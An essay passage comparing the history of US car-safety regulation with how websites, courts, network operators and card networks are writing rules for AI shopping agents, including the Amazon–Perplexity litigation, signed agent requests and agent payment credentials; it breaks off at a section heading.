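The Hoover conference considered car design in 1924. H. M. Crane, technical assistant to the president of General Motors (GM), chaired its committee on the motor vehicle, according to the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Measures for the Relief of Traffic Congestion* (1930). Crane's committee made 26 recommendations on safer design and three on regulating it, as Weingroff reports in *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*. The conference urged manufacturers to keep improving brakes, lighting and controls, and left the work to them.

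Insurers also paid more attention to drivers than to cars. *The Road's Toll*, a 1931 newspaper report, cites the country's largest accident insurer as finding that 90 per cent of the cars in fatal accidents had been in perfect condition. But a car in perfect condition could still have a rigid steering column and a hard metal dashboard. The insurer had counted broken cars, so its figures could not show how many of the dead would have survived in better-designed cars.

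Carmakers were still blaming drivers and roads in the 1960s. John Gordon, GM's president, told a safety congress in 1961 that it was unrealistic to expect cars to be crashproof. He said that giving up on teaching drivers, and trying to make collisions harmless instead, was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking".

The industry was right that better roads save lives. Kenneth Stonex, a GM engineer, cleared fixed objects from within 100 feet of the roads at the company's proving ground, so that a car leaving the road had little to hit. Engineers were building many of the same features into the new Interstate highways. President Kennedy told Congress in 1961 that deaths per mile on the new expressways were a fraction of those on ordinary roads. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, objected that this approach cost GM a few engineers' salaries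 while the public paid for the roads. That may explain GM's enthusiasm, but it isn't evidence against Stonex's approach.

The argument about drivers was weaker. Commerce Secretary John Connor pointed out that police recorded accidents mostly in terms of traffic violations, which made nearly every accident look like a driver's fault. The Bureau of Public Roads found that the drivers who had accidents were almost entirely different from one year to the next. Removing every driver who had two or more accidents in one year would have had almost no effect on the next year's total. Most accidents happened to ordinary drivers, so the states could not solve the problem by taking a few reckless drivers off the road.

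Gordon's argument also treated the cause of a crash as the cause of the injury. If a driver looks away for a second and hits a tree, the mistake causes the crash, but the driver may die from a second collision, between the chest and the steering column. A column that collapses can prevent that death without making anyone drive better. It is also in place on every drive, whereas a safety campaign has to persuade the same driver again every day.

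### Insurers and crash research

One insurer, Liberty Mutual, tried to redesign the car. It spent $250,000 over ten years on a project with the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, which produced two experimental vehicles called Survival Cars. The second, in 1961, had 24 major safety features, including a roll bar, a safer steering assembly and a smooth bonnet to reduce injuries to pedestrians. By Nader's account, carmakers were hostile and other insurers were indifferent. He noted that Ford put eight of the features into its experimental Mustang of 1963 but dropped them all before production.

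In 1959 insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), but at first it did little to change how people thought about cars. It gave grants to state safety programmes, and its president argued that the states should control traffic safety. Nader found no mention of vehicle design in its literature. He also accused insurers of knowing about unsafe designs for years and accepting confidential compensation from carmakers for some claims, without warning policyholders.

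Doctors and public health researchers made a stronger case for changing the car. William Haddon, a physician who worked for New York State, argued for studying and controlling accidental injuries with the methods used against disease. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor, promoted Haddon's work in Washington and in 1964 hired Nader as a part-time consultant at $50 a day. Haddon later ran the first federal car-safety agency and in 1969 became president of the IIHS.

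### How Congress took over

Congress began with small steps, authorising federal standards for brake fluid in 1962 and for seat belts in 1963. In 1964 it passed a bill from Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, that required cars bought by the federal government to meet its safety standards. The next year the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, issued 17 standards for 1967 models, including standards for padded dashboards, seat-belt anchorages and steering columns that absorbed impact.

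Roberts' law gave carmakers a reason to change their designs but did not require them to change the cars they sold to the public. Carmakers also influenced the standards. Nader complained that the agency let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers, and that the standards mostly endorsed safety equipment the companies already sold as options.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The book began with the Chevrolet Corvair, a GM car that Nader believed was prone to losing control and rolling over. He also attacked the organisations that had taught Americans to blame the driver. At the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, the executive director and his assistant worked in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants, but groups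 funded by the car and insurance industries paid most of their salaries.

Nader made a similar charge against the National Safety Council, which replied that the motor industry had funded just over 14 per cent of its 1965 spending on traffic accidents. That share is too small to prove that carmakers controlled the council. But Howard Pyle, who testified for the council, agreed with the carmakers that Congress did not need to pass further laws on vehicle design.

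In March 1966 newspapers reported that GM had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. GM's president, James Roche, apologised at a nationally televised hearing, and Nader's book became a bestseller. The scandal probably did more to make the law strict than to bring it about, because President Johnson had already promised legislation in January, after annual road deaths rose 30 per cent in four years, and sent Congress his bill a week before GM admitted to the investigation.

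Carmakers first opposed any bill. They then offered to accept one that allowed the Commerce Secretary to set standards but did not require it, with the companies and states taking the lead. By the House hearings they were asking for mandatory standards. Ribicoff had criticised Johnson's bill for letting the secretary decide whether to set standards. The Senate passed a tougher version by 76 votes to 0 and the House passed its own by 371 to 0, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress.

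### What the 1966 Act required

The Act required the Commerce Secretary to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967, based on existing standards, and new and revised ones a year later. The federal rules therefore drew on the industry's earlier work. Carmakers had cited existing national standards when they argued against Roberts' bill. According to Nader, those standards came from the industry's associates in the American Standards Association and the Society of Automotive Engineers.

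Each standard had to be practicable, meet a safety need and set an objective test. The secretary had to consult an advisory council, most of whose members represented the public. Manufacturers certified their own cars and did not need government approval before selling a model, but federal inspectors could enter factories and examine records.

Once a federal standard took effect, no state could apply a different standard to the same aspect of a car's performance. If the federal standard required a windscreen to withstand a certain impact, for example, California could not demand a stronger windscreen in cars sold to the public, though it could in cars it bought for its own police. States could still regulate features that no federal standard covered. Johnson had warned state governors that 50 sets of design standards would "breed chaos". Hoover had let the states adopt traffic codes at their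 own pace, but a factory could not easily build a different car for each state.

The fine was up to $1,000 for each car that broke a standard, with a maximum of $400,000 for a related series of violations. A company that sold 100,000 such cars would pay at most $4 a car. Other parts of the law could cost it more. A court could stop sales, and the manufacturer had to repair or buy back faulty cars that dealers had not yet sold. It also had to notify owners of safety defects by certified mail. A company that met every federal standard could still be liable in court to injured customers.

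A companion law required every state to run a safety programme that met federal standards, or risk losing some of its federal highway money. It covered drivers and roads, including licensing, accident records and the places where most accidents happened.

### Deaths per vehicle and per mile

The Dominion (1933), a New Zealand newspaper, printed an estimate of 33,740 American road deaths in 1931. Dividing that by the 25.8 million vehicles in the Hoover conference's figures gives 13.1 deaths per 10,000 vehicles. The Federal Highway Administration now puts the 1931 totals at 31,963 deaths and 26.1 million vehicles, or 12.2 deaths per 10,000. At that rate, there would have been about 364,000 deaths in 2024, given the number of vehicles registered that year, instead of 39,254.

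| Year | Deaths | Per 10,000 vehicles | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 11.8 | 21.0 |
| 1931 | 31,963 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 1975 | 45,500 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Between 1923 and 1931, deaths per mile fell by 30 per cent, but deaths per vehicle rose slightly because the average vehicle's annual mileage grew from about 5,600 to 8,300. Nader disliked the per-mile rate for this reason. Traffic deaths per 100,000 people had barely changed, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. The National Safety Council answered that mileage measures exposure to danger. The per-mile rate is better for judging whether a rule made driving safer, and the population rate is better for judging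 how much harm cars do.

The National Safety Council's latest *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* show some improvement, with a rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. However, the council counts deaths slightly differently from the government.

### How much of the fall was due to cars

The CDC, the federal public health agency, describes the fall in deaths as a successful public health response and dates systematic safety efforts to the 1960s. But deaths per mile had already fallen by 70 per cent between 1925 and 1960. The mix of victims was also changing. The New Republic (1926) reported that 60 per cent of those killed in 1925 were pedestrians, and padded dashboards would not have protected them. William Cox's 1927 comparison of cities gives some idea of what driver laws achieved in those years.

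The evidence is much better from 1960 onwards. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2015) combined evaluations that compared cars built just before and just after each safety improvement. For every 1,000 drivers killed in a certain type of head-on crash in cars without modern protection, energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879. Wearing lap-and-shoulder belts as well would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, to 510, and adding air bags would have cut those by 25.3 per cent, to 381.

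Kahane applied this method to deaths in cars and light trucks across the country. Occupant deaths per mile fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. Vehicle technology alone would have reduced the risk to 44 per cent of its 1960 level. Everything that vehicle technology does not explain, including better roads, drink-driving laws, emergency medicine and changes in who was driving, would alone have reduced it to 43 per cent. Together they reduced it to 19 per cent (44 per cent of 43 per cent). Kahane did not measure how much each of these other factors contributed.

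The 1966 Act had little effect at first because people kept their old cars. By 1975 vehicle technology had cut the risk by less than 10 per cent, so most of the fall in risk in the decade after 1965 had other causes. Kahane points to the baby boomers growing out of their dangerous teenage years, new Interstate highways, more driving by women and, towards the end, the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. From 1983 to 2012 vehicle technology accounted for most of the improvement.

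Kahane estimated that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives. Seat belts saved more than 330,000 of them, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Vehicle risk fell abruptly between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws got millions of people to wear belts that had been in their cars for years. Kahane attributes the lives saved by belts to the vehicle, although they depended on a conduct rule as well as a design rule. His total also includes equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily or before a standard required it, so it is not an estimate of what the 1966 Act achieved.

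### Who made each kind of rule

The table shows the main parties behind each kind of American rule. "Paid" means paying for the work of making the rule, rather than for complying with it.

| Kind of rule | Proposed | Paid | Drafted | Enacted | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Eno, safety groups, motor clubs | Eno; later car, insurance and railway groups | Eno; later a motor club's lawyer and a mixed committee | Police, city councils, state legislatures | Police and courts |
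| Admission | Public officials, safety groups, some car owners | States; Hoover conference sponsors | State officials with car owners; the same motor club lawyer | Cities, then state legislatures | Motor vehicle departments, police, courts |
| Liability and insurance | State officials; insurers proposed milder laws | States and insurers | Legislators; insurers wrote the policies | State legislatures | Vehicle registries, insurance commissioners, courts |
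| Signs and signals | State highway officials and engineers | Highway departments and engineering societies | Engineers | States and cities, using national manuals | Police and courts |
| Design, before 1966 | Carmakers, safety groups, some states | Mostly carmakers | Mostly industry engineers | Carmakers by choice; states for basic equipment | Carmakers; states for basic equipment |
| Design, from 1966 | Doctors, Nader, members of Congress, Johnson | Federal government | Federal officials, starting from existing standards | Congress, then the Commerce Secretary | Federal safety agency and courts |

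## Websites and network operators as rule-makers for agents, 1994 to 2026

The web's first conduct rule for automated visitors, like New York's traffic code, came from a private person frustrated by the disorder. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran an early website, proposed that site owners list the pages they wanted such visitors to leave alone. Most of the visitors were crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages, often for a search engine, and a badly written one could overload a small server. Koster settled the format on a mailing list with other engineers, some of whom wrote crawlers themselves.

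### A request in a text file

The owner puts the list in a text file called robots.txt, at a fixed address on the site. A short one might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Disallow: /account/
```

The asterisk means the rules apply to every crawler. The other two lines cover all pages whose addresses begin with /checkout/ or /account/. An owner who objects to only one crawler can put its name in place of the asterisk.

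A crawler that follows the convention reads this file first and skips the listed pages. The server doesn't check whether it did. If a program requests a checkout page anyway, the server sends it, unless the owner has set up a login or a block. Koster acknowledged in his 1994 text that the convention was "not enforced by anybody". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer body that publishes technical standards for the internet, made it a proposed standard only in 2022. Koster wrote that version with three Google engineers, and they warned that the rules were no substitute for real access controls.

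Search engines mostly complied with robots.txt because they wanted site owners to keep letting them in, and owners wanted the readers that search engines sent. This arrangement suits an agent acting for one person less well. Google, for example, generally ignores robots.txt when a user has asked one of its tools to fetch a particular page, because a person chose the page. The same argument could apply to the agent buying concert tickets. Robots.txt is also poorly suited to governing how agents behave on a site, since its standard commands cover which pages a program may fetch but not how fast it may reload them or how many tickets it may hold.

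### Trespass, hacking and ticket bots

A site owner can go to court if a bot's operator ignores its request to stay away. In December 1999 eBay sued Bidder's Edge, a company that copied listings from many auction sites so that shoppers could compare them. Bidder's Edge was making about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5 per cent of the requests eBay received. In 2000 a federal judge in California ordered it to stop, using the old tort of trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone else's movable property. The load was small, but the judge reasoned that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge if it won. About 64 companies making that many requests would have equalled all of eBay's other traffic.

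California's Supreme Court made trespass claims over the use of computer systems harder to win in 2003. Intel had sued a former employee, Ken Hamidi, for sending critical emails to its staff. The court required proof that he had damaged Intel's computers or impaired their working, or threatened to, and held that annoyance at the emails' content was not enough.

Sites increasingly turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which also allows private lawsuits. Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) involved a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' passwords. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided that a site could revoke a company's access even if the users had consented. A company that continued after a cease-and-desist letter was then violating the CFAA, as Jones Day's *Authorized by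 the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

The same court took a different view of pages that anyone can read without a password. hiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that this probably did not break the CFAA, because a site open to everyone gives no permission that it could withdraw. But later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

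Congress wrote a narrower rule for tickets in the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which made it illegal to bypass the security measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its queue. The Act also bars people from reselling tickets that they know, or should know, were obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce it. The first cases, in 2021, led to penalties of about $31 million against three New York ticket brokers, who could afford to pay only $3.7 million.

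The Act is a conduct rule, like a speed limit, and does not ban buying tickets with software. If a seller allows four tickets per customer and an agent waits its turn and buys two, the agent's user has not broken the Act, even if the seller's terms forbid agents. If the user sends ten agents to get around the four-ticket limit, the Act may well apply.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important lawsuit about agents so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant that can shop. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the assistant works. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site.

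The two companies had already quarrelled about agents. In a letter of 31 October 2025 to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, Amazon (2025) complained that an earlier service had bought goods through Amazon accounts managed by Perplexity, which meant customers might have trouble returning them. Amazon said Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies settled terms, but then sent Comet in without telling anyone. Amazon noticed in August 2025 and contacted Srinivas twice in September, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*. It also tried to block the assistant but failed.

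Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports claims under the federal CFAA and California's computer-fraud law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon complained that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

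Perplexity's main defence was that its customers, not the company, visited Amazon. In its appeal, quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, it compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser. When someone opens Amazon in Safari, nobody thinks Apple has visited Amazon. Perplexity's fallback argument was that even if it had gained access, Amazon's customers had authorised the assistant to use their accounts.

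On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found the question close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the whole case. Amazon passed the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. Chesney followed Power Ventures on the customers' consent because Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stay out. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused to make Amazon post the $1 billion bond Perplexity requested, because she had too little information to estimate what Perplexity might lose.

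The Ninth Circuit suspended the ban before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Several outside groups then filed briefs for Perplexity. Mozilla, which makes its own browser, supported EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), and the judges later drew on the brief's technical description of Comet. Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a law that Congress passed decades before such tools existed.

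On 4 August 2026 the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains their reasoning. They first found that only the browser on the user's computer, not Perplexity, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. They then found that Perplexity had not used the assistant as a tool to gain access, because the user had gained access with the assistant's help, and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA applies to people and companies, and the judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person". The California claim failed for the same reason.

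The judges had two further reasons to side with Perplexity. First, the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, a shopper who used Comet might have been committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. Second, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges thought a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

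The Ninth Circuit judges insisted that they were not creating a general law of AI agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the passage in which they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In comments added to the article, law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which they confirmed that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

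The result depends heavily on where the browser runs. OpenAI's Operator ran in a browser on OpenAI's own computers, so those computers did connect to the sites it visited. A court could follow the August decision and still hold OpenAI responsible for that access. Yet a shop would receive much the same clicks and bear much the same costs with either product. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and other people's sites. Following this advice reduces a company's legal risk without improving its agent's behavior.

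In his comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman also sees a tension with an earlier ticket case. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as Goldman understands the facts, supplied software that brokers used to grab scarce seats. If only the user counts as the visitor, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers instead. Goldman suggests that a software company may become responsible once it helps its users enough, but the August decision does not define how much help that takes.

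Amazon asked all the Ninth Circuit's judges to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by data from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the judges misunderstood how Comet works, Amazon may be able to reopen the question of access. The appeals court had ruled only on the temporary ban, so the district court still had to decide whether Perplexity had broken any law or contract.

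### What the marketplaces' terms allow

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, a limit that hacking law does not have. Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use when they open an account. If a customer uses an agent in a way that breaks those conditions, Amazon can close the account or, in principle, sue the customer, though few retailers would want to. To hold the agent's maker liable, Amazon has to show that the maker also accepted the conditions, or use another legal theory, such as that the maker wrongly induced customers to break them.

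A shop can also block an agent. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

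eBay put its position into its user agreement. From 20 February 2026 the agreement prohibited access by automated means without eBay's express permission, and named "buy-for-me agents" and software driven by language models. It also named any process that tries to place orders without human review. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, added a notice to its shops' robots.txt files in July 2025. It ruled out automated scraping and any purchase in which the agent paid without a final review step.

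Suppose an agent finds a vase and adds it to the basket, and its user then reviews the order and pays. That review would satisfy Shopify's 2025 rule on purchases. The agent would need permission on eBay even to look at the vase. Amazon also claims the right to refuse an agent, regardless of who pays.

eBay and Amazon wrote rules for their own marketplaces, while Shopify wrote a default for a very large number of independent shops. The Hoover conference had similarly offered towns a traffic ordinance with a blank for the town's name. But a town had to adopt the ordinance, whereas a shopkeeper who never looked at robots.txt already had Shopify's rule.

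Other marketplaces have made deals instead. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting people buy products inside ChatGPT, starting with those of Etsy's American sellers. In January 2026 Shopify and Google announced a common protocol for purchases by agents. A shop that joins such a scheme can recognise the agents that buy from it, but usually has to accept the other company's terms.

### How an agent can sign its requests

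A site that wants to treat agents differently from people, or one agent differently from another, must be able to tell them apart. Sites have traditionally relied on the name a program sends to identify itself, but a program can send any name. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to develop a form of identification that is harder to forge. The group started from a design written by engineers at Cloudflare and Google.

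The method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The company that runs the agent keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. Creating a signature for a message requires the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

Take the agent that wants to buy concert tickets:

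1. The agent prepares its request for the ticket page. Its software makes a short message containing the ticket site's name, the time and an expiry time, and signs it with the private key.
2. The agent sends the request with the signature, the identity of the key and the web address where its operator publishes the public key.
3. The ticket site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts or if the time has run out.
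4. The site decides what to do. It might let the agent in, limit it to one request a second, send it to a page built for agents or refuse it.

The message names the ticket site, so a dishonest site that receives a signature cannot use it to pose as the agent elsewhere. The expiry time limits how long anyone can reuse a stolen signature at the same site.

A valid signature is good evidence that the request came from someone who holds the private key behind a particular web address, but not that the agent is safe or competent. The site doesn't learn who the user is, or whether that user approved the purchase and set a limit of $200. Card networks are building credentials that deal with some of this at the time of payment. A web address also may not lead to anyone a ticket site could sue, since the owner may have registered it through a company that hides the owner's name. Tracing an agent as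 the police trace a number plate would require a public registry like the one Hadfield proposes.

Most small sites will never check a signature themselves. Many leave it to Cloudflare, a network company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites and can block visitors before they reach a site. In 2025 Cloudflare began accepting Web Bot Auth signatures and created a category of "signed agents", with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent among the first. Cloudflare's customers can write their own rules for the category.

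Cloudflare therefore acts partly as a licensing office. It decides which agents to list, and a new company that it leaves out may find many sites harder to use. In July 2025 it also began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. That policy applied to crawlers that collect text for AI companies, not to agents acting for users. Still, it shows that one company can change the rule for a great many sites in a day, whereas the Hoover conference spent years persuading legislatures one at a time. A site that distrusts Cloudflare's list can check the keys itself, because the signatures don't require a middleman.

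### Few agents identify themselves

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, recorded what companies had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Twelve were chat assistants, five were browser agents and thirteen were products for business tasks.

| What the index looked for | Agents |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 of 30 |
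| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 of 30 (ChatGPT agent) |
| No published results of the company's own safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| No published information on testing by outsiders | 23 of 30 |

The researchers judged that 13 of the agents worked at the highest levels of autonomy, and found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. They worked mainly from public material, so a company that tested its agent thoroughly but didn't publish the results would look the same as one that ran no tests. This makes the figures a weaker measure of safety, but it matters less for identification, because a site can't use an undisclosed practice to recognise an agent.

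Companies have a reason not to sign their agents. Unlike driving on the right, signing benefits whoever does it only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. Suppose an agent can complete 90 of every 100 purchases at a shop that takes it for a person. If it signs, and the shop refuses all outside agents, it completes none. Its honest maker would have a product that fails at that shop, while a less scrupulous rival could keep selling one that works. Shops could change this by giving signed agents benefits such as faster access or fewer puzzles to prove that they are human. Motorists faced a simpler choice, because the state required plates and the police could stop a car without one.

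### Shutting out rivals

Perplexity contends that Amazon is really protecting its business. It told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle skips the sponsored ones. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse lends this some support. Amazon objected, Constantin reports, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages and show people products without regard to their history. Some customers might miss the personalisation, but they chose to send an agent, and the objection has nothing to do with security.

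Amazon replies that a shop should be able to choose whom it deals with. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon has not always met that standard itself. Its Buy for Me feature, launched in 2025, buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers, and in early 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon, which had asked Meta for a similar option, answered that the shops could opt out.

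A better argument for letting sites set the rules is that they bear the consequences when an agent misbehaves. They carry the extra traffic, handle the returns when an agent orders the wrong item, and answer to customers whose accounts have been broken into. Amazon's evidence of loss in the Perplexity case was weaker than this. It passed the $5,000 threshold by counting the time its staff had spent keeping Comet out, and a site could create that kind of loss by deciding to fight any agent it disliked.

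The costs justify rules about conduct, such as limiting how often an agent may reload a page and requiring it to identify itself and handle passwords carefully. A site could apply these rules to every agent, including its own. The costs do much less to justify refusing a compliant agent because a competitor made it. This distinction hardly matters for a small shop, since shoppers who want to use an agent can go to another shop. Amazon, which Bloomberg Law calls the world's largest online marketplace, is harder to avoid.

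A power to exclude would also affect people who are not selling anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which joined a brief for Perplexity, pointed out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, often using access that users have volunteered. If a platform could make the use of those tools illegal hacking by sending a letter, it could choose who was allowed to investigate it. Goldman thinks site owners need some legal power to fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they need and doubts that the courts will find it easy to draw the line.

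## Payment networks as rule-makers for agents, 2025 and 2026

A website's owner can set rules only for that site. To make a purchase online, an agent also needs a way to pay, often a Visa or Mastercard. These two companies can set conditions for agents at every shop that takes their cards, including shops whose owners have never thought about agents.

### Rules by contract

A bank must agree to Visa's rules to issue Visa cards or handle card payments for shops. Visa says the rules govern the participation of its "financial institution clients". A shop usually signs a contract with its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments, rather than with Visa, and that contract requires the shop to follow Visa's rules. Visa's page for shopkeepers and cardholders refers shops to their contract with the acquirer for further requirements.

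These contracts cover a very large number of merchants. Rain (2026), a payments company that belongs to both networks, reports that its cards work at more than 175 million merchant locations in over 200 countries. A card network can change its rules for all those shops without a vote in any legislature. It also doesn't have to show them the full rules, and Visa leaves competitive information and some security details out of its published rule book.

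A network enforces its rules in three main ways. It can fine a bank, which may pass the cost on to the shop. It can allow a chargeback, which takes back the shop's payment for a disputed purchase. It can also exclude a company. A business that loses access to both Visa and Mastercard can no longer serve most American cardholders.

The networks grew out of the banks' own cards. Bank of America launched a credit card in California in 1958 and began licensing it to banks in other states in 1966. Those banks took over the scheme in 1970 and renamed it Visa in 1976. A rival group of banks built what became Mastercard. During the 1960s banks posted millions of cards to people who had not asked for them, and thieves stole some from the mail. In 1970 Congress banned sending unrequested credit cards and capped cardholders' liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. In 1974 it gave cardholders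 a right to dispute billing errors, and in 1978 it wrote separate rules for debit cards.

Congress had decided that cardholders would not pay for most fraud, and the networks' rules determined which bank or shop paid instead. That gave banks a strong reason to detect stolen cards, something cardholders could do little about. The networks later went further than the law, which capped a cardholder's liability at $50. Backbase, a banking software company, notes that customers came to expect zero liability.

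### How an agent pays

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agents' payments on 18 April 2026. Mastercard has a similar scheme called Agent Pay. Under either scheme, the agent buying two concert tickets for at most $200 would have to go through additional steps before and after the payment.

A firm must register before the agent it offers can pay for anything. Visa requires this of any platform that lets users place orders through agents, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide. Mastercard must recognise an agent before the agent can use Mastercard's special payment credentials, according to Nevermined, a payments start-up. Registration ties an agent to a company, as a number plate ties a car to its owner. It also works as a licence, because the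 network can refuse to grant it. Unlike Hadfield's proposed register, neither network's list has to be open to the public.

The user then adds a card, and the network replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that a thief can't use elsewhere. Mastercard's tokens also identify the agent. Eco, another payments company, explains that a user who stops trusting one agent can cancel its tokens in the bank's app without affecting other agents. If one agent keeps causing chargebacks at the same shop, Mastercard can spot the pattern without asking the bank to close the customer's account.

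The user can also limit the credential. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes a virtual card for agents that Mastercard introduced in September 2026. Cardholders can cap spending, choose which shops the agent can use, or require it to ask before it pays.

Both networks also provide for a record of what the user wanted. Mastercard announced its version, Verifiable Intent, on 5 March 2026. According to PPC Land, it links the cardholder's identity, the instructions, and the dealings between agent and shop that led to the purchase. Visa requires the platform to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep the records. Both networks confirm who gave the instruction with passkeys, which are login keys that people unlock on their own device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Visa lists Barclays, HSBC UK and ING among the European banks that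 have completed live purchases by agents in this way.

At the ticket site, the agent has to show that it is a registered agent and not a scalper's bot. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which The Defiant dates to October 2025, helps shops tell the difference. Mastercard says it uses the signed web requests that Cloudflare checks for many sites. If the site accepts the agent, the payment request goes through the acquirer and the network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it.

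The bank can easily check the amount, so it can decline a $206 charge on a credential capped at $200. It is much less likely to notice that the tickets are for Sunday instead of Saturday, because an ordinary payment request includes the shop and the total but not the date of the concert. A cap that applies to each payment separately can also miss overspending. An agent that buys a pair of tickets for $175, decides they are the wrong ones and buys another pair for $175 has spent $350 without exceeding the $200 cap.

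If the user complains, the bank opens a dispute and the parties can look at the record. Mastercard expects this "clear audit trail" to settle disputes quickly and fairly. It should help establish the facts, because the agent's provider would struggle to claim that the user asked for something else when the record contains the words "Saturday" and "$200".

### Google's protocol and OpenAI's

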